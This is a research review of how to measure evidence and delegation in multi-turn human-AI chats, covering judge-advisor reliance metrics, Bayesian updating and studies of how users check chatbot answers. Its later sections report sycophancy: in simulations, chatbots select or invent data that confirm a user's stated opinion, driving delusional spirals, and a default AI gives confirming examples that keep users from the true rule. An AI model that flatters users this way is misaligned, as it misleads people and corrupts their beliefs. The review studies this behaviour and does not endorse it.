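# Measuring evidence and delegation in multi-turn human-AI collaboration

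## How one-shot experiments measure evidence and delegation

Research on human-AI reliance, mostly in psychology and human-computer interaction, is about when people let an AI system's output shape what they decide or produce, and whether they do so in the right cases. It grew out of older work on automation in aviation, driving and medicine. Most of its findings come from experiments in which a person faces a question, an AI gives a single answer, and the person accepts or rejects it. The experimenter knows the correct answer from the start. But people now often use AI at work or at home by conversing with an assistant that runs on a large language model. They reword requests, try things out, check part of what comes back and edit the rest, and sometimes the assistant asks them a question.

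Units of evidence and delegation are hard to count in a conversation. A unit of evidence is one observation from which a user learns how reliable the AI is, and a unit of delegation is one decision to hand something to the AI. The design of a one-shot experiment makes both units clear, so these experiments come first.

### A long chat, and the terms for its parts

In a made-up but ordinary case, Marta sits on the board of a housing co-operative and has to write two pages on whether to replace the building's gas boiler with a heat pump. She asks an AI assistant how heat pumps cope with old buildings and then what one would cost. She hasn't said how many flats there are, and the assistant assumes 20 when there are 32. She gives the right number and gets a new estimate. Out of curiosity, she also asks the cost of a system with boreholes, but the reply is vague and she drops the idea. When she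 asks for a draft, the assistant asks whether the readers are residents or the board. She answers and receives four paragraphs. She rewrites two, deletes one and pastes in the other unchanged, along with a figure for yearly running costs that she never checks.

A turn is one user message and the AI's reply, so Marta's chat has six. Together they make up a session, which is all the turns a user spends on one piece of work. The history of a message is everything both sides have said earlier in the session. When Marta asks how heat pumps cope with old buildings, that is consultation, because she wants information and keeps the decision. Pasting in a paragraph is adoption, which means taking over some or all of an AI output after seeing it. The running-cost figure also involves delegation, because she leaves a piece of work to the AI and lets the result stand.

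Reliance is the wider term, for any observable behaviour in which a person lets AI output shape what they decide or produce. Trust is the attitude behind it, but either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who does not trust a bank advisor but still concludes that following the advice is the best available decision. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of overreliance that covers two mistakes: accepting an output that is wrong, and delegating where delegation is undesirable. Marta has made the first mistake if the running-cost figure is off by half, and arguably the second if the figure is right but the board needed someone who understood it.

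We can't tell from the chat how often Marta learned something about the assistant's reliability, or how often she delegated. The wrong number of flats may count against the assistant, or against Marta for leaving the number out. She delegated once if the whole draft is the unit, and also once if only the unchecked figure counts, but perhaps four times if each paragraph was a separate decision.

### Answer, advice, final answer

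The usual experimental design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, comes from research on human advice. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Sniezek and Buckley introduced it to study social influence. The judge, who has to make the decision, first answers alone, then sees the advisor's recommendation, and then keeps or changes that answer. In the AI version, a model is the advisor. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 empirical papers that measured appropriate reliance on AI, meaning reliance on correct advice but not on incorrect advice. In 20 of them, people answered before seeing the advice.

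Without that first answer, a researcher cannot tell whether the AI changed anything when a person's final answer matches the AI's, because the person might have given the same answer anyway.

To compare the measures, suppose Anna and Ben each answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions with help from the same AI. Alone, each person gets 12 right and the AI gets 14. The table shows the results, using Schemmer and colleagues' labels.

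| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Label | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance | 2 | 0 |
| wrong | right | wrong | incorrect self-reliance | 3 | 5 |
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance | 2 | 0 |
| right | wrong | wrong | incorrect AI reliance | 1 | 3 |
| right | right | right | left out | 9 | 9 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | left out | 3 | 3 |

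The simplest measure is the agreement fraction:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers

Anna and Ben both score 15/20, or 75%. Twelve of those fifteen matches, though, are questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The switch fraction removes them:

switch fraction = answers switched to the AI's ÷ questions with initial disagreement

Both have a switch fraction of 3/8, or 37.5%, under the formula in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023). Raees and Papangelis describe the same measure as a share of all decisions, which would make it 3/20, or 15%, so two papers can report very different switch fractions for identical behaviour.

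On both measures Anna and Ben are indistinguishable. Yet Anna finishes with 13 correct answers and Ben with 9, three fewer than he had before he saw any advice. The pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed picks up the difference:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

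Anna's relative AI reliance is 2/5, or 40%, and her relative self-reliance is 2/3, or 67%. Ben scores zero on both. A person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both. Simply following the AI more often would raise relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance.

This excludes twelve of the twenty questions. Schemmer and colleagues argue that when all three answers are the same, nobody can establish objectively whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Under the older convention, which keeps those questions, Anna would count as overreliant on four of the six occasions when the advice was wrong, although she switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one only once. Excluding the other three seems right if the aim is to measure the effect of the advice. But the remaining counts quickly become small, and Anna's relative self-reliance is based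 on only three questions.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the two measures with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it. With the highlighting, relative AI reliance rose from 29.59% to 38.87%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance went from 71.87% to 69.45%, a change well within chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced the neglect of good advice without making people more likely to accept bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by only 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice, and that their effect on how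 often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice. The two studies used different outcome measures, so their figures cannot be compared directly, but the newer result gives little reason to think that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

For numerical estimates there is a graded measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

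If Marta guesses that a heat pump costs €40,000, the AI says €60,000 and she settles on €46,000, she has moved 6,000 of the 20,000 towards the advice, which gives a weight of advice of 0.3. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and a weight of one means she adopted it entirely. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 such results from 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. What people knew about the advisor mattered most. They moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose description suggested low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for high quality. Many people's expectations of an advisor therefore affect how much they rely on it before they have seen it get anything right or wrong.

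An average weight of 0.3 on advice can hide different behaviour, as Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. One person might move three tenths of the way toward the advice on every question, while another might ignore it seven times out of ten and copy it the other three. The difference matters for counting delegations, because only the second person handed over any answers completely. Love and colleagues asked 89 people to estimate proportions of blue and orange on a screen, and found that averaging on each question was the most common pattern. Earlier work by Soll and Larrick had found a mixture, with weights peaking at zero, one half and one.

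In all of these measures, the unit of delegation is roughly one question with one piece of advice. The unit of evidence is different. Schemmer and colleagues gave no feedback during the 16 main reviews, so participants could see what the AI said but not whether it was correct. Their measures record reliance but not what participants learned.

### An experiment that records both units

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, set out to record both. They recruited 240 adults in the United States through the platform Prolific and gave each of them three tasks with what looked like one multipurpose assistant: deciding whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a one-day trip under constraints, and answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials per task, for a total of 7,200 trials. Instead of using a live model,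 the researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time in grammar, 60% in travel planning and 90% on pictures, with the errors placed at random in each block of ten. Equal numbers of people did each task first, second and third.

At the start of a task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were in their own ability and how likely the AI was to be right on the next trial. On every trial, they were asked, "Do you want to answer this yourself, or let the AI answer for you?" After choosing, they saw the AI's answer, the correct answer and, if they had given one, their own answer. They then gave both ratings again before the next trial.

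Participants chose before they saw what the AI had to offer, unlike in the judge-advisor order. Because they could not inspect an answer, find it plausible and adopt it, their choice was delegation in a strict sense, and a clearer case of it than anything in Marta's chat. Biswas and colleagues argue that such binary choices are also common in real products, citing code editors and writing assistants that offer a suggestion for the user to accept or dismiss. The comparison is imperfect, because a programmer reads the suggested line before accepting it.

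Participants received feedback on every trial, whether or not they had delegated. In ordinary life, what people learn about an assistant depends on what they delegate to it, so someone who never lets it plan a trip never learns how well it plans trips. Here, everyone saw ten clear outcomes per task, whatever they chose. Although each trial combined one piece of evidence with one decision about whether to delegate, the researchers could analyse the two separately.

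In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) show how much depends on the feedback. They kept the judge-advisor order but made the advice a live chat of up to five minutes about a single question. The first four chats established the assistant's track record, and the fifth measured how much participants relied on it. When participants learned the correct answer after each chat, a consistently accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that information, the wrong assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one. People can evidently talk to a system at some length without getting a usable idea of how reliable it is. Biswas and colleagues also needed feedback because their measure of learning requires every trial to end in a definite right or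 wrong.

### The Bayesian step

The yardstick is Bayes' rule, the standard account of how far a belief should move when new evidence comes in. Applied to a string of right and wrong answers it takes a simple form. A person's opening belief behaves like a memory of earlier answers, some right and some wrong, and every new answer adds one to the tally. The correct change in belief after outcome number t is

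step = (outcome − current mean belief) ÷ (prior weight + t)

where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, the current mean belief is the Bayesian one just before the trial, and t counts the outcomes so far, including the new one. The prior weight is the size of the imagined memory. A person with a weight of 2 will swing about with each new answer, and a person with a weight of 50 will hardly move.

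People cannot report their prior weight directly, so Biswas and colleagues inferred it from two hypothetical questions at the start of each task. They asked participants how likely they would think the AI was to be right on the trial after next if its next answer were correct, and how likely if that answer were incorrect. A larger gap between the two replies indicates a lighter prior. For a perfectly consistent person, the gap equals 1 ÷ (prior weight + 1).

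Say a participant starts at 60% and expects to move to 64% after a correct answer or 54% after an incorrect one. The gap between the two forecasts is 0.10, so the prior weight is 9. If the first answer is correct, the step is (1 − 0.60) ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.04, and the belief should rise to 64%, as the participant forecast. If the second answer is wrong, the step is (0 − 0.64) ÷ (9 + 2), or about −0.058, and the belief should fall to about 58%.

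Biswas and colleagues then regressed the changes people reported on the changes the formula prescribes. A slope of 1 would mean that people updated as Bayes' rule requires. The slope was 0.52, with a standard error of 0.06, so participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula prescribes. Where it called for a rise of four points, they typically reported about two. Psychologists call this conservatism and have known about it since the 1960s from experiments unrelated to AI.

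The direction of the effect is probably reliable, but its size calls for some caution. The slope of 0.52 comes from 3,430 updates, fewer than half of all trials, because many replies to the hypothetical questions failed the strictest checks (some people, for example, expected to think less of the AI after a correct answer). Looser rules brought in up to 6,560 updates and gave slopes between 0.47 and 0.49, so the exclusions do not seem to drive the result. The benchmark is harder to assess because the prior weight comes from people's forecasts of their own reactions. If people overstate how strongly one answer would sway them, they will look conservative afterwards even if their real updating is sensible. Random error in the forecasts would also tend to pull the slope below 1.

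Slow learning also differs from conservatism, because even a perfect Bayesian with a strong prior can still be wrong about an AI after ten trials. By the formula, the participant with a prior weight of 9 who sees three correct answers out of ten in the grammar task should end with an estimate of 44%, well above the true 30%.

### Does a rational user start afresh with each task?

Biswas and colleagues also compared the belief a person held at the end of one task with the belief the same person reported at the start of the next, before any evidence about the new task. The coefficient was 0.296, with a standard error of 0.043, so a closing belief ten points higher went with an opening belief about three points higher. They reasoned that a rational user would reset completely, giving a coefficient of zero, because the tasks are unrelated and the assistant's performance may vary between them.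 By that standard the carry-over is a bias, which they describe as belief inertia.

The benchmark of zero carry-over between tasks is doubtful. It is rational only for a person who believes that competence at one task carries no information about competence at another, and the experiment gave participants no grounds for believing that. Participants thought that one system performed all three tasks, and how well a system does one task is usually some guide to how well it does another. Suppose a person thinks that, across assistants in general, accuracy on one task correlates with accuracy on another at 0.3 and varies about equally on both. Under the usual linear assumptions, learning that an assistant is ten points better than expected at grammar should then raise the expectation for travel planning by three points, which is almost exactly the carry-over in the experiment.

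Carry-over did mislead participants. Because everyone met the same three accuracy levels, the remaining tasks averaged 45% accuracy after the 90% task and 75% after the 30% task. Participants could not have known this, so their inference may still have been reasonable even though the experiment's design made it fail. To show that carry-over is a bias, we would need to know how strongly the accuracies of real assistants correlate across tasks, which the experiment did not study.

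It is also unclear how much carry-over took place. Some people are more optimistic about machines than others. They will report high beliefs at the end of one task and at the start of the next, so the two will correlate even if nothing carries over. The same experiment found such differences, with each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation associated with an opening belief 8.43 points higher. Biswas and colleagues checked whether personal differences could explain the carry-over, but they adjusted for AI literacy and enjoyment of thinking, not for general trust, their strongest predictor. When they compared each participant only with themselves, in an appendix analysis, the carry-over coefficient fell to 0.041 with a standard error of 0.050, which is indistinguishable from zero.

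That does not rule out the effect either. The within-person analysis has only two observations per participant, and the opening belief in the second task influences the closing belief used to predict the opening belief in the third. This overlap usually biases the estimate downwards, so 0.296 is probably too high and 0.041 probably too low. The random order of the tasks provides better evidence, because chance decided whether a person's previous task was accurate or inaccurate. In a model that used the previous task's actual accuracy as the predictor and left out belief, the coefficient was 0.088 and clearly different from zero. If accuracy and opening belief are both on a scale of 0 to 100, people who came from the 90% task started about five points higher than people who came from the 30% task. Experience with one task seems to have a modest effect on expectations for the next.

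### What went with the choice to delegate

Biswas and colleagues also modelled the probability of delegating on each trial from the belief about the AI and the self-confidence that the participant had reported just before. With both in the model, the coefficient was 1.92 (standard error 0.32) for belief and −1.54 (standard error 0.34) for self-confidence. These are changes in log-odds for a move from 0 to 100% on each scale. A belief ten points higher therefore multiplies the odds of delegating by about 1.21, and self-confidence ten points higher multiplies them by about 0.86. If the probability of delegating starts at 50%, the first change raises it to about 55% and the second lowers it to about 46%.

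Confidence significantly predicted delegation on its own (−1.12) and was a stronger predictor after adjusting for belief. Its effect was too uncertain to support a conclusion only on the first trial of each task, before any feedback. The paper's introduction wrongly states that confidence did not predict delegation once beliefs were in the model.

An older idea in automation research is that people delegate when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in themselves. If people chose purely by this comparison, the two coefficients would be equal in size and opposite in sign, and they are close to that. Biswas and colleagues call belief the dominant driver, but the difference in size is 0.38 and each estimate has a standard error of more than 0.3, so the ranking is not very secure. The researchers also did not assign beliefs or confidence at random, so the coefficients describe associations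 with delegation that may not be causal. Asking people to state a belief just before every choice may also have nudged them to choose in line with it, which is a risk in any design that measures the two so close together.

The link between belief and delegation was strongest in grammar, weaker in travel planning and weakest for pictures, where most people delegated anyway. The AI's accuracy was always 30% in grammar and 90% for pictures, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of accuracy from that of the subject matter or its difficulty. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed in difficulty.

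### The caveat about conversation

Biswas and colleagues say they studied a single transfer of control, not the series of small decisions that makes up a long chat. They think their framework could in principle apply to conversation, since further AI turns can count as further pieces of evidence, but they concede that both units become "substantially noisier to define" over several turns. The formula requires an outcome of 0 or 1 and a running count of outcomes. The reply about 20 flats provides neither, because it was a sound calculation on a wrong assumption, and the corrected estimate on the next turn was partly Marta's work. The delegation model requires a yes or no on each trial, but Marta kept one paragraph, threw one away and rewrote two. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly object that judge-advisor measures assume the user's contribution can be separated from the AI's.

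Biswas and colleagues name three confounds in conversations that would make it hard to isolate the link between belief and delegation. The first is exploration strategies, which are how people try different requests or tasks to find out what an AI can do, and how they decide when to stop. Marta's question about boreholes was both a request for help and a test of the assistant, but counting requests would classify it as reliance. The second is prompt-refinement skill, the ability to rewrite or extend a request in response to what came back. A skilled user gets better answers from the same model, so the accuracy she observes depends partly on her, whereas in the experiment it was 30, 60 or 90% for everyone. The third is mixed-initiative control, which means that either side may ask, propose, act or change direction. The assistant's question about the readers shaped the draft before Marta had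 seen any of it, and although she answered the question, she had not chosen to settle it first.

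## What counts as one piece of evidence about the AI

In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, every trial added exactly one outcome to the tally. Five conditions made this possible: each trial concerned a single item, participants learned the outcome immediately, the AI's success on one item did not affect its success on the next, its accuracy stayed the same throughout a task, and participants did not influence its answers.

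The answers were not quite independent, because exactly three of the ten grammar trials had correct answers. A participant who knew this could have been certain, after seeing three correct answers, that the rest would be wrong. But participants did not know about the quota, so it was reasonable for them to treat each answer as independent.

### How the conditions fail in a chat

Suppose the assistant's first reply to Marta, about heat pumps in old buildings, makes ten claims, and nine of them are right. She starts with the belief from the earlier example, 60% with a prior weight of 9. If the reply counts as right because most of it is right, her belief should rise to 64%. If one error makes the whole reply wrong, it should fall to 54%. Scoring the reply at 0.9 gives 63%, and treating the ten claims as ten separate answers gives 76%. None of these is obviously the correct reading, and all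 of them ignore that an error in the price would matter more to her than an error in a technical detail. Such replies are common. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) point out in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that a single response often contains several facts, claims and reasoning steps, each with its own level of uncertainty.

Outcomes also arrive late or not at all. Marta would need a winter's energy bills to check the running-cost figure. By then the company behind the assistant may have replaced the model, and the bills would be evidence about a system she no longer uses. If the board votes against the heat pump, she will never find out whether the figure was right.

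The replies also aren't independent. A language model produces each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so the estimate for 32 flats probably uses the same price per flat as the estimate for 20. If that price is wrong, a single mistake has made both estimates wrong. The assistant's accuracy also varies, because the subject changes from turn to turn and models can become less accurate as a conversation gets longer.

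Finally, Marta influences the signal herself, as she did by leaving out the number of flats. Her messages can also reveal her opinion. If she writes that she doubts heat pumps work in old buildings, the assistant may agree only because she said so, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Its agreement would then be weak evidence about both heat pumps and the assistant's reliability.

### One user, two opposite verdicts

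In a worked example, a user believes that an assistant is right 60% of the time, again with a prior weight of 9. In one chat she gets five correct replies that agree with one another, and her belief rises to 66%. Whether she has learned too much or too little from them depends on how many pieces of evidence the five replies count as.

If the last four replies only restate the first, she has one piece of evidence, and the benchmark is 64%, a rise of four points. Her estimate rose six points, 1.5 times as much, so she overreacted. If the replies are five independent successes, the benchmark is (5.4 + 5) ÷ (9 + 5), or 74.3%, a rise of 14.3 points. Her six-point rise is only 0.42 times that, and a researcher would call her conservative.

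Most real conversations probably lie somewhere between the two. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which pupils from the same school give similar answers and so carry less information than the same number of unrelated pupils:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Here n is the number of replies, and the correlation measures how strongly replies in the same chat tend to be right or wrong together. Using the effective number in the Bayesian formula is an approximation, but it shows the pattern.

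| Correlation between replies | Effective number of replies | Benchmark belief | Actual move ÷ prescribed move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 64.0% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 66.3% | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 69.4% | 0.64 |
| 0 | 5 | 74.3% | 0.42 |

If the correlation is about 0.54, the user is updating as a perfect Bayesian would. The same behaviour can therefore count as overreaction, conservatism or correct Bayesian updating, depending on the correlation, which the researcher has to assume or estimate separately. The slope of 0.52 that Biswas and colleagues found can be read as conservatism only because their design fixed the correlation in advance.

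Repeated errors cause the same problem, except that counting each one lowers the benchmark. If the assistant carries one false assumption through five estimates, the benchmark is 54% when the resulting errors count as one failure and 38.6% when they count as five.

### Answers that nobody checks

The user in the example knew that the replies were correct. More often, a user knows only that a reply looked right, which is much weaker evidence because a language model's wrong answers usually look right too.

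Suppose 95% of correct replies and 80% of incorrect ones look plausible to her. If the assistant is right 60% of the time, a plausible-looking reply has a 64% chance of being correct (0.57 ÷ 0.89). One such reply should raise her estimate of the assistant's accuracy from 60% to about 60.4%, a tenth of the rise that a confirmed correct answer would justify. Five of them, even if fully independent, should raise it to roughly 62%. A user who moved to 66% after five plausible replies that she never checked would have raised her estimate three times as much as she should have. If correct and incorrect replies look equally plausible to her, they should not change her estimate.

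How much evidence a chat provides depends heavily on whether the user checks the chatbot's answers. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people said they most commonly checked by looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources, or seeing what other internet users had written. Only 38.9% said a high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check. The study concludes that people do not check consistently or systematically.

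Self-reports of this kind are unreliable, so Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded what people did. They gave 199 participants six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first showed that they recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared next to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could keep chatting with the chatbot, press a button for a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

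Most participants behaved the same way throughout. 82 people opened at least one non-AI page on every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Thirteen per cent neither consulted a source nor sent the chatbot another message. The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere (log-odds coefficient 0.02, standard error 0.25). People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open a non-AI page. Trust may stop people from checking, but Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so people who had checked and found errors may have reported less trust as a result.

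Two users can get very different amounts of evidence about the AI from the same chat. The user with the more favourable opinion of the AI will probably collect less evidence, so an overly favourable opinion may last a long time.

Even checking an AI's answer does not always reveal whether it was right. In Yazan and colleagues' study, opening more non-AI pages was not associated with higher accuracy (−0.03, standard error 0.08), perhaps because they had picked questions on which web sources conflict. Consulting other AI sources was associated with higher accuracy overall. This association was clear when the original chatbot was right, but when it was wrong, the estimate was small and could easily have been due to chance. One explanation is that the second AI reads the same misleading pages as the first, so its agreement is partly repetition rather than new evidence.

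Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether showing users how sure a model is helps them. They had 192 people each answer eight difficult medical questions with prepared AI responses, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either one score for the whole response, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words. The word-level shading made people agree with the AI more. The step-level scores did not increase agreement, but they led people to search the web and open the supplied links less often. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Participants with step-level scores therefore appear to have used the model's estimate of its own reliability in place of an outside check, although models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The differences between displays may not be due to the level of detail, because each display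 also used its own uncertainty calculation and graphics.

### Scrutiny in real conversations

Those experiments gave people a set of questions and an obvious opportunity to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) is the largest study of everyday use (this is Ahana Biswas, not the Biswas of the delegation experiment). It covers 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to have recorded. Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort the users' messages. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to something checkable. In 28.7% of those, the user asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer, and in the rest the user carried on.

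The answers seldom gave users much to check. A detector flagged 31.9% of them as invoking research, reports, experts or another authority, while 1.33% contained a web address. The detector was imprecise, but after correcting for false alarms, Biswas and Lin still estimated that about 16 answers invoked an authority for every one that contained a web address. Users can ask for support in the chat, but the reply comes from the same system that made the claim, so it is not independent evidence.

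Scrutiny was also very uneven. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. The measured correlation within conversations was 0.207, meaning that about a fifth of the variation in scrutiny lay between conversations. This figure describes what users did, so it cannot replace the correlation in the table, which is about whether replies were correct. Because turns within a conversation are correlated in this way, 1,000 turns from 100 conversations contain far less information about users' checking habits than 1,000 turns from 1,000 conversations.

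The 28.7% share could be too high or too low. Someone who carried on may have looked the answer up in another window, and someone who asked "Are you sure?" may have learned nothing from the reply. One human reviewer agreed with 89% of the language model's "request for support" labels and 92% of its "dispute" labels, but nobody measured how many such messages the model missed.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) reports that, in 9,830 conversations with its assistant Claude, users who had it produce something like a document or code were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than other users and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning, though they gave more detailed instructions. Anthropic notes that these users may have tested the result outside the chat, for instance by running the code. Such a test would be good evidence about the AI, possibly better than anything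 in the conversation, but it wouldn't appear in the transcript.

### Wording changes how much an answer counts

The formula gives every outcome the same weight, but people respond to how an answer is worded. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 450 participants on how wording affects reliance. They report that polite openings such as "I'm happy to help!" made a model seem more competent and that people in turn relied on it 30% more.

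The 30% in this version is the difference between groups of users, sorted by how much more competent they found the agent that used greetings. These impressions weren't randomly assigned, so people already inclined to rely on that agent may also have rated it as more competent. An earlier version by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), which describes three experiments with 50 people each, suggests that adding a greeting has a smaller effect. Participants played a trivia game in which they saw only the start of an AI answer, such as "I'm certain it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. Relying on a correct answer earned points and relying on a wrong one lost them. One agent opened half of its answers with a greeting, and another, otherwise identical, never did. The greetings raised reliance by 1.68 percentage points on average. The evidence for an effect of polite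 wording is fairly good, but the direct effect in these experiments was small.

In another of the 2024 experiments, participants answered the same geography questions with two agents. Both agents used moderately confident phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", but one otherwise sounded very confident and the other otherwise sounded unsure. People relied on those phrases about five percentage points less often when they came from the confident agent, even though they rated that agent as more competent overall. They seem to have judged each phrase against the agent's usual tone. The weight of a reply therefore depends on the replies around it, so a researcher can't fix it in advance. Zhou and colleagues did not study whole conversations, however, and they measured reliance on answers. They did not test whether wording also affects how much a confirmed success or failure changes a belief.

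Yazan and colleagues found something similar with a chatbot that used emojis and friendly phrases. When its answer was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high as with a neutral chatbot. The effect for correct answers was almost as large (0.66 in log-odds, against 0.72 for wrong answers), though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore probably increased agreement in general, although they present the effect as a danger specific to wrong answers.

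### When the AI repeats the user's own view

Sycophancy distorts the count of evidence more than wording does, because it makes the evidence depend on the belief it is supposed to test. Several models from 2026 show the consequences. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents the most explicit one. In this model, a user wants to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe (in the model, they are). She starts undecided, at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

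1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so with a probability of 70%.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of data that she does not see. Each points towards safety with a probability of 3/5, whereas it would do so with a probability of 2/5 if vaccines were dangerous.
3. The chatbot reports one item. In an impartial round this is one of the two pieces at random. In a sycophantic round it is whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if that means making it up.
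4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

A naive user assumes that every reply is impartial, so each reply multiplies her odds by 1.5 in favor of the claim it supports. One misleading reply raises her belief that vaccines are dangerous from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. After twelve more misleading replies than accurate ones, she is over 99% sure of this false claim. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

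They simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, such spirals almost never occurred. When the chatbot was sycophantic in every round, half of the users ended up deluded. Even one sycophantic round in ten raised the rate detectably. Chatbots that made up replies at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer.

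The chatbot can mislead the user without inventing anything. Suppose it always flatters her but reports only true data. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, at least one of its two pieces of data supports her in 64% of rounds, and it reports one that does. When she says that they are safe, it reports a misleading piece only if both are misleading, which happens in 16% of rounds. An undecided user states each opinion half the time, so 40% of what she hears is misleading, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous, most of the true facts she hears are misleading. Three misleading replies in a row at the start are enough to make her that sure.

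Chandra and colleagues also modelled an informed user, and found that warning her made spirals much rarer but did not eliminate them. She knows exactly how the sycophantic chatbot selects its replies but not how often it does so, so she has to estimate that frequency and the truth about vaccines at the same time. When 10% to 50% of rounds were sycophantic, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. They became less common at higher levels, because constant agreement is easy to notice. For this user, a chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous than one that invented facts, presumably because selection is harder to detect.

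The model assumes that there is one question with two possible answers, that the user knows how strongly each piece of data bears on it, and that she never looks anything up outside the chat. It also assumes that she states opinions at random, in proportion to her beliefs. People do not usually do this, and someone who always stated the view she found more likely would get a different series of replies. Chandra and colleagues chose the parameter values for plausibility and report that the overall pattern does not depend strongly on them. The simulations show that a spiral does not require irrational users, but because they include no human participants, they do not show how often real users spiral. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) later modeled the same feedback in continuous time, as a system in which opinion can settle in either of two states, one of them delusional.

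*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) provides human data and begins with a short proof. Suppose a user picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to her belief in it, and the AI then generates examples as if that hypothesis were true. If she mistakes the examples for independent evidence, her belief in each hypothesis will, on average, stay exactly the same. Individual users still become more confident, without getting any closer to the truth. If users' average belief in a hypothesis starts at 30%, it will still be 30% after many rounds, but by then most users will be nearly certain either that the hypothesis is true or that it is false.

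To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a rule for sets of three numbers by talking to an AI based on GPT-5.1. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their hypothesis and how confident they were in it, and then the AI gave a new example. When the examples came from a fixed random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when the AI followed its default behaviour. Confidence fell by 56.8 points with random examples and rose by 5.4 points with the default AI.

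The examples in the default condition generally fitted the true rule, so counting correct replies would have given the AI a nearly perfect score. But the examples were uninformative because they also fitted whatever the user already believed. A participant who guessed "increases by two" and then saw 8-10-12 received a correct answer, but she could not have learned from it that her guess was wrong.

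The experiment is limited by its task, which was abstract, had little at stake, and took a median of 5.4 minutes. More people dropped out before the final confidence rating with random examples (16.1%) than with examples chosen to confirm their guesses (1.8%). This may have distorted the comparison somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a 62-point gap.

### Can turns simply count as more evidence?

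A defender of the Bayesian approach might reply that conversation raises no special difficulty, because each turn just adds evidence. They could cite Biswas and colleagues, who point out that with independent pieces of evidence, it makes no difference whether a person updates after each one or on all of them at once. If so, a researcher wouldn't need to decide where one piece ends and the next begins.

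The reply is correct in principle, and it even extends to dependent evidence. Bayes' rule needs the probability of the whole series of outcomes, which is a product:

P(all outcomes | accuracy) = P(first | accuracy) × P(second | accuracy, first) × P(third | accuracy, first two) × ...

If the second reply repeats the first, its outcome is certain once the first is known, so the second factor is 1 and the belief does not change further. An independent second reply counts in full. Because the probabilities already account for how much the second reply depends on the first, no one has to decide how many pieces of evidence there are.

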